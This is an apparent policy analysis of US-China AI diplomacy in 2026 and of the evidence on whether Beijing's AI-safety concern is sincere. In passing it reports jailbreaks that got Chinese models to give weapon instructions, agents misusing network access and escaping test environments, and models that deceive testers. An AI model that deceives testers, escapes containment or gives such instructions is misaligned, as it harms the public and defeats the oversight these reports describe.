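Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 is better seen as the start of preparations for the present AI dialogue than as the start of the dialogue itself, as it is sometimes described. According to Asia Times (2026), news of a planned AI dialogue came out only on 21 July. Fudan University (2026) says the visit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented it mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

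The formal agreement came during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' nearly identical announcements together. Both say the dialogue will cover risks and benefits and that there will be a channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text kept "AI", though China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

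Neither announcement defines an incident or names the agencies in charge. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has presented the plans for the dialogue, but China has no equally visible lead official. Authority over AI in China is also divided among agencies, which could slow the channel. If an AI agent on a server in China began attacking an American water company, the US government would want to know within hours whether the Chinese state was behind it. The foreign ministry would have to ask the CAC, the police, the intelligence service and the army before it could answer.

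A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the September summit the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was operating.

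Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the promised "next exchange" might mean this meeting. If so, the governments kept their promise even if their technical experts never met. No separate session had been widely reported by early December.

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations". He did not say what they were. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

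### Military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an agreement that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first part would cover even a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation.

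VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for co-ordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention weapons or armies. Xi may well have accepted Bessent's version during the talks. But until Beijing confirms it, other countries can hold China only to the broader phrase about human control, which Xi had already used in July. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

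In a 2021 paper for United Nations arms control talks, China said that weapons should stay under human control and that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority. A 2022 paper proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover very few weapons and would not apply, for example, to a drone that hunts people by itself but has an off switch.

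China has supported some international statements on military AI but not others. It endorsed a general call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 but did not endorse the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024. It has also not joined an American-led declaration on military AI.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He expects that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make.

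China's civilian risk documents do not set those limits. Neither the CAC's filing rules nor TC260's framework covers the army's own systems, so the detailed advice on permissions, human approval and shutdown applies to an agent in a power company but not to one in a missile brigade. The EU's AI Act also excludes military systems.

### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing prefers to write global AI rules in a forum where every country has a seat. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for equal rights to develop AI and for a governance body under the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI. China co-sponsored the first, an American resolution on safe AI, and a few months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

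There is a good argument for using the United Nations, because a model released in Hangzhou or San Francisco can be used against a hospital in Nairobi, and Kenya has no say in either country's rules. The UN also suits China, which has many allies among developing countries and can use the forum to present American chip controls as an obstacle to their progress. But bodies that need agreement from nearly 200 governments tend to move slowly and produce general principles, and few of those governments have the staff to judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

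Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, help developing countries get access to AI, and bring national policies and technical standards closer together. They did not propose letting it inspect laboratories or stop training runs, so it would do more to spread AI than to restrict it.

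Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Partnering with China does not mean joining the organisation, so the number is only a rough guide to its membership. The partnerships do suggest that support for Chinese leadership is strongest in the Global South. The United States is unlikely to follow because, in words quoted by VOA, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

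### The dispute over slowing down

None of these bodies or agreements would limit how fast anyone develops AI. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown. The proposal, which was his and not the American government's, angered Beijing. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports his prediction that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He accepted that a slowdown would eventually require China's co-operation. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

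China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan observes that the ministry treated a personal blog post as if it were White House policy. But Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared, calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. After the summit, he told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes".

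Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected to Amodei's plan, saying that Amodei wanted China's help in slowing AI while openly trying to widen America's lead over China. He has a point, because if both countries stopped for a year, the eight-month gap that CAISI estimated in April would be unchanged, and American companies would have had another year to collect chips that Chinese companies cannot buy.

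US chip controls make such suspicions hard to dispel. They already slow down China alone, and to Beijing an American request to slow down for everyone's safety looks much like them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

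The objection that a slowdown would preserve American dominance does not apply to every design, however. Suppose the two governments banned any training run above 10^26 operations. No released Chinese model was known to have passed that level by October, so the ban would hold back American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. Beijing did not offer a design of its own. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had more reasons to co-operate on AI than to compete, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He spoke of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, but the published account has nothing about slowing down.

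Washington would fear such a ban because the United States would give up a lead in return for a promise it could not easily check. Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but a training run takes place inside an ordinary data centre and may look like commercial work from outside. A company could also divide the run among several sites or find a method that needs less computing power. American officials already doubt Chinese developers' good faith. In September, KPBS reports, three US security agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and the technique common.

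Inspectors could look for unusual electricity use, check a data centre's records, or rely on chips that report their location and activity. The last method would probably be the most reliable, but it raises concerns about *anquan* in its other sense, security. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Beijing could see a chip that lets Washington verify China's compliance as a means of foreign control over Chinese computers.

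Export controls may also make checking harder over time. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply. American sales records become a poorer guide to China's computing power as it makes more of its own chips.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would need much less trust. American and Chinese testers could run each other's tests on public open-weight models and compare the results without sharing unreleased models. They would still have to leave out the most sensitive hacking and weapons tests, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid also gives the other side some idea of how to break into one.

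## How can outsiders tell whether China's stated concern guides its conduct?

Before exchanging tests or accepting limits, a foreign government will want to know whether Beijing's warnings about AI affect what Beijing does. Speeches can't settle this, because a government would make them whether it feared losing control of AI or merely wanted to look responsible. Acts that require China to give something up are better evidence, but only if fear of catastrophe explains them better than the Party's other aims, such as controlling information, protecting technology and gaining support abroad.

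### How much each kind of evidence is worth

China's willingness to discuss AI safety is weak evidence that concern guides its conduct, because talking requires little of it. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was at first unreceptive to American requests to discuss AI safety, then agreed once it saw little downside.

Outsiders can weigh a piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the concern were real with how likely it would be if the concern weren't. An observer might start by thinking there is a 50% chance that fear of catastrophe guides Chinese policy. If a worried government would give a speech about loss of control 90% of the time and an unworried one 70% of the time, hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate only to 56%.

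Suppose officials block a leading developer's model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. If a worried government would have done this by now 30% of the time and an unworried one 3% of the time, the block should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the government is worried from 50% to 91%. If officials have never blocked a model for this reason, the estimate should fall only to 42%, because even a worried government may not yet have seen a model it considered dangerous enough. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why blocking one leading model can be stronger evidence of concern than many speeches, and why never having blocked one is fairly weak evidence of indifference.

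| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Which words the leaders have approved | They cost little and serve diplomacy |
| Guidance | Which dangers officials and experts have thought through | Companies can ignore it |
| Binding rules | What the state is prepared to demand | Officials may not enforce them |
| Budgets and staff | What the state will pay for | China publishes few relevant figures |
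| Enforcement | Which breaches officials will punish | It needs a rule that someone can break |
| Delayed or restricted releases | That something mattered more than a quick launch | The reason may be commerce or secrecy |
| Published tests | What a developer or institute measured | Bad results can stay private |
| Research papers | What scientists are working on | Officials may not read them |

Outsiders can't infer the motive for a restriction from how heavily it burdens companies or their staff. Some major platforms suspended role-play features while they reviewed them under China's new rules on human-like AI, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The companies gave up a popular product, but the rules concerned matters such as addiction and child protection. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly surrendered their passports in 2025 because they might know state secrets,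 a serious restriction that has little to do with safety.

Outsiders know even less about what the leaders privately believe. When asked how well the leaders understand AI, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the China Media Project that "we don't really know". He looks at whom they listen to. One is Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, who has received a personal letter from Xi and argues publicly for action on AI safety. Yao's standing shows that the argument can reach the leaders, but they may not accept it.

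### The 2023 chatbot delay

The best-known case of China holding back AI products began soon after ChatGPT appeared. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 by invitation only. In April the CAC published draft rules that would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output. The Carnegie Endowment calls this standard effectively impossible to meet.

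Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures, published in July, adopted many of the suggestions. The measures called for developers to take effective steps to improve the quality of their training data instead of guaranteeing it. They took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of the month.

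The wait lasted about five and a half months from Baidu's launch. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, puts it at roughly six months in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode about a two-week trip in July 2026. He cites the wait in answer to Americans who say that China will never slow down.

The episode does show that the state can hold back its largest technology companies even when delay is damaging. Baidu waited to launch despite strong reasons to go ahead. ChatGPT had just shown that China was behind, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June.

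The delay to Ernie Bot shows much less about how officials treat catastrophic risk. The CAC was worried about what chatbots would tell the public, and companies could keep training better models in the meantime. Zhipu published the weights of a small model, ChatGLM-6B, in March 2023 and those of its successor in June. Officials who feared what people might do with a model would have had more reason to stop those releases than to delay Ernie Bot, which Baidu could switch off at any time. The models of 2023 were also too weak to do much harm, so the delay doesn't show how officials would treat a dangerous one.

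Officials also softened the requirements when delay became expensive. The NDRC, the economic planner, signed the final rules directly after the CAC, which the Carnegie Endowment takes as a sign of the NDRC's growing influence. Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor, titled her analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

The Carnegie Endowment also suggests that officials may since have relaxed a little about chatbots because a chatbot's answer reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. That reasoning makes sense for political content, but one user might be enough to cause serious harm if a chatbot explained how to make a dangerous virus.

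### The case that the concern is real

The American campaign group MIRI argues that China wants to co-operate on AI risk, but it cites only statements as evidence. Labenz makes a broader case, pointing to China's record of regulating technology, the growth of its safety research and Xi's July speech, which he finds more cautious about AI than anything from a prominent American politician. That comparison is reasonable, but it only covers what politicians say.

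Labenz considers it a real failure that Chinese companies did not publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. His best guess is that companies and officials both see standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. Sheehan's similar explanation is that Chinese developers already have a lot of compliance work and don't add voluntary tests to it, while lightly regulated American developers have put more effort into such tests.

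This would excuse the companies if the government had written the missing standards, but it hasn't.

Kendra Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast that she thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her view fits Beijing's refusal to slow down, and she points to the amount of regulation it is planning. Until those rules are issued, however, the plans are only slightly better evidence than official speeches.

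### The case that it is mostly talk

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. He notes that in 2024 the Americans brought technical experts to the talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also cites China's poor record on arms control and wants Washington to tighten its export controls.

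His evidence is about what China wants from the United States and reveals little about what Chinese regulators do at home. A government can want more chips, and refuse a limit that would keep it in second place, while still fearing an AI accident. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither country agreed to slow down at the September summit, and that Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Treating a refusal to slow down as proof of insincerity would therefore mean judging both governments insincere.

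Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* uses the behaviour of Chinese models as evidence. In December 2025 researchers at the China Media Project reported that simple jailbreaks had made DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max give instructions for making anthrax and explosives. One of the jailbreaks was three years old, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. The researchers ask why a country so fixated on regulating AI lags on something so basic.

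Working safeguards are harder to fake than a speech, so checking for them is a good test of concern. But weak safeguards can come from a lack of money or skill as well as a lack of concern. Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of America's lead in safeguards, and that the other American companies are much more like the Chinese ones. If he is right, poor safeguards are common among developers in both countries and are weak evidence about Beijing's attitude in particular.

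Another sceptical reading is that "loss of control" means the Party's loss of control over society or over companies. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy gives this some support, describing a cycle in which the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. On that pattern, stricter rules were likely in 2026 anyway, because Chinese models had nearly caught up, so new rules alone would be weak evidence that the Party fears a catastrophe. But this reading is less able to explain the content of the official texts, because a Party interested only in its own authority would have little need for TC260 to warn about models that deceive their testers.

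Chinese officials may also be sincere but worried about different things. Sheehan suggested to ChinaTalk, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Beijing feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than Washington does, and so worries less about terrorists using AI to make weapons. Gewirtz disagreed because he thinks the Party plans obsessively for the worst case. In his view, Chinese officials have doubted that AI adds much to what weapon-makers can already do. Either view would explain why China doesn't require tests of whether AI can help make weapons, even if its warnings about loss of control are sincere.

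Labenz found a similar difference over open weights. Officials and researchers seemed comfortable with them partly because they believe the state could get rid of a dangerous model inside China by removing it from websites and pressuring cloud companies. Labenz calls this a blind spot because no other government could do the same.

### On the agenda but undecided

Sheehan's view, that Beijing is considering AI safety but hasn't settled its position, lies between these two. He bases it partly on what people involved in TC260's 2025 framework told him.

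Sheehan also sees a pattern in how Beijing handles new technology, which he calls "control, harness, govern". With the internet, the state first controlled online speech, then used the technology to modernise the economy, and only later passed laws on data, privacy and monopolies. He thinks AI is just entering the last stage, with the rules on AI companions as an early example. On this view, binding rules on catastrophic risk could still come, and their absence so far doesn't show that the leaders were feigning concern.

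*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by three researchers who studied CnAISDA, reaches a similar conclusion. It says the network could become important, but that the test is whether it can help China move from talking about frontier risks to reducing them. It also notes that DeepSeek signed the first set of Chinese industry commitments but was missing from the second.

This view fits the mix of detailed guidance and missing duties better than either of the others, but it would be hard to disprove, because an undecided government could do almost anything. It also becomes less convincing with each year that passes without a decision. Sheehan's conversations took place before Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could hack, and he later heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted. Some officials seemed shaken, while others treated it as another cyber problem.

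Chinese experts may be ahead of policymakers in their thinking about AI risks. Geopolitechs observes that academics in China debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policy. Scholars' concern is therefore weak evidence about the state.

### Counting papers

The best figures are for research output. Concordia AI's count, described in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), includes only papers and preprints about large models or AI for scientific research to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It leaves out work on smaller models, and therefore many papers relevant to safety. It also leaves out subjects such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

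ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* reports the figures from the 2025 edition, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports those from 2026.

| Period | Chinese frontier-safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| About May 2024 to June 2025 | 26 |
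| June 2025 alone | About 36 |
| April 2026 alone | 57 |

The last two rows each cover a single month, so a conference deadline could have inflated them, but the growth is too large and steady to be an accident. Labenz guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. Nobody has published these papers' share of all Chinese AI research, so safety research may have grown no faster than the field as a whole.

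The papers are mainly evidence about scientists. Of the 28 main research groups that Concordia AI identified in 2026, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has much closer ties to the state, co-wrote about one paper in ten.

### Money, disclosure and penalties

No figure exists for what the Chinese government spends on AI safety. Nick Corvino writes in ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* that independent safety work in China has "basically no money", and estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to safety work. EconoTimes points out that Chinese donation data don't separate AI safety from other research, so nobody can check his claim about China precisely.

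The lack of donations is also weak evidence of how concerned officials are. Corvino attributes it largely to laws that put charities under Party leadership and restrict foreign money, and these laws also affect many other causes. State spending on safety work at its own institutes would be a better measure. But CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory do a great deal of other work, and no published figures show how much of their money or staff goes to safety.

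Two counts of the safety results that Chinese developers publish seem to conflict. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 models had their own published safety results, and nine had them by launch. Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

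Both figures can be right, because Concordia AI counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts models. If a company reports on one model out of a hundred, Concordia AI counts it as reporting, while SemiAnalysis counts 99 models without reports. The 3.6% also includes models from as far back as 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Neither count includes tests that companies kept private. It is more informative that SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering all three of hacking, biology and loss of control.

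The state's own effort still goes mostly to everyday harms. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led benchmark begun this summer addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers. The CAC took filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 companies on the government's approval list, which probably includes other kinds of registration. These approvals show that officials can check many products, but not that they check them for dangerous abilities.

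Chinese regulators have fined technology companies heavily for reasons other than AI risks. In 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and in July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws. No penalty for a model's dangerous capabilities is publicly known. That is to be expected, since no rule limits those capabilities, and it doesn't show whether developers have been careful. There is also no widely reported total for fines over illegal chatbot answers, so the penalties can't be fully compared.

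### Biases in the record

Translation can make a statement sound more definite than it was. Western newspapers reported that Xi had endorsed open-source AI models in a July speech. He used the slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放), which AI Under Heaven traces to a 2017 policy document and interprets as a broad term for sharing. Under that interpretation, the speech conflicts less with his warning about loss of control. But Alibaba announced two days later that its next model would be open, so Chinese companies may have understood him much as the newspapers did.

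Counting public incidents would make the companies that disclose more look more dangerous. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, notes that Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai once ran a public list of the software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Colville found Chinese technical papers that describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none that reports an agent escaping a properly secured test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed escapes.

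State media, at least in English, are a poor guide to domestic policy. On 14 September 2026 a China Daily editorial called American appeals for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, as CNA reports. The same day, TC260 published its warning about AI that speeds up its own development. Someone who read only the editorial would conclude that China dismisses the risk.

Much of the evidence in English also comes from a single group, Concordia AI, which produced the paper counts, the company disclosure figures and a leading index of model risk. Labenz, NDTV, EconoTimes and ZDNet Korea repeat its numbers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

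Western authors often have a stake in the answer. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI, which is easier to argue for if China is willing to stop too. McGuire wants tighter export controls, and CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) begins with how Chinese AI threatens American national security. Anthropic sponsored Labenz's episode, though he paid for his own trip.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans anxious about losing to China pick out evidence that confirms their fear, mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. Hopeful readers can make the same mistakes when they treat a draft standard as a rule in force, or one cautious laboratory as typical of the industry. Findings that go against an author's interests deserve more trust. Examples include Labenz's admission that Chinese safeguards are weaker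 than the best American ones, and the poor scores that Concordia AI publishes for Chinese models even though it works with Chinese officials and developers.
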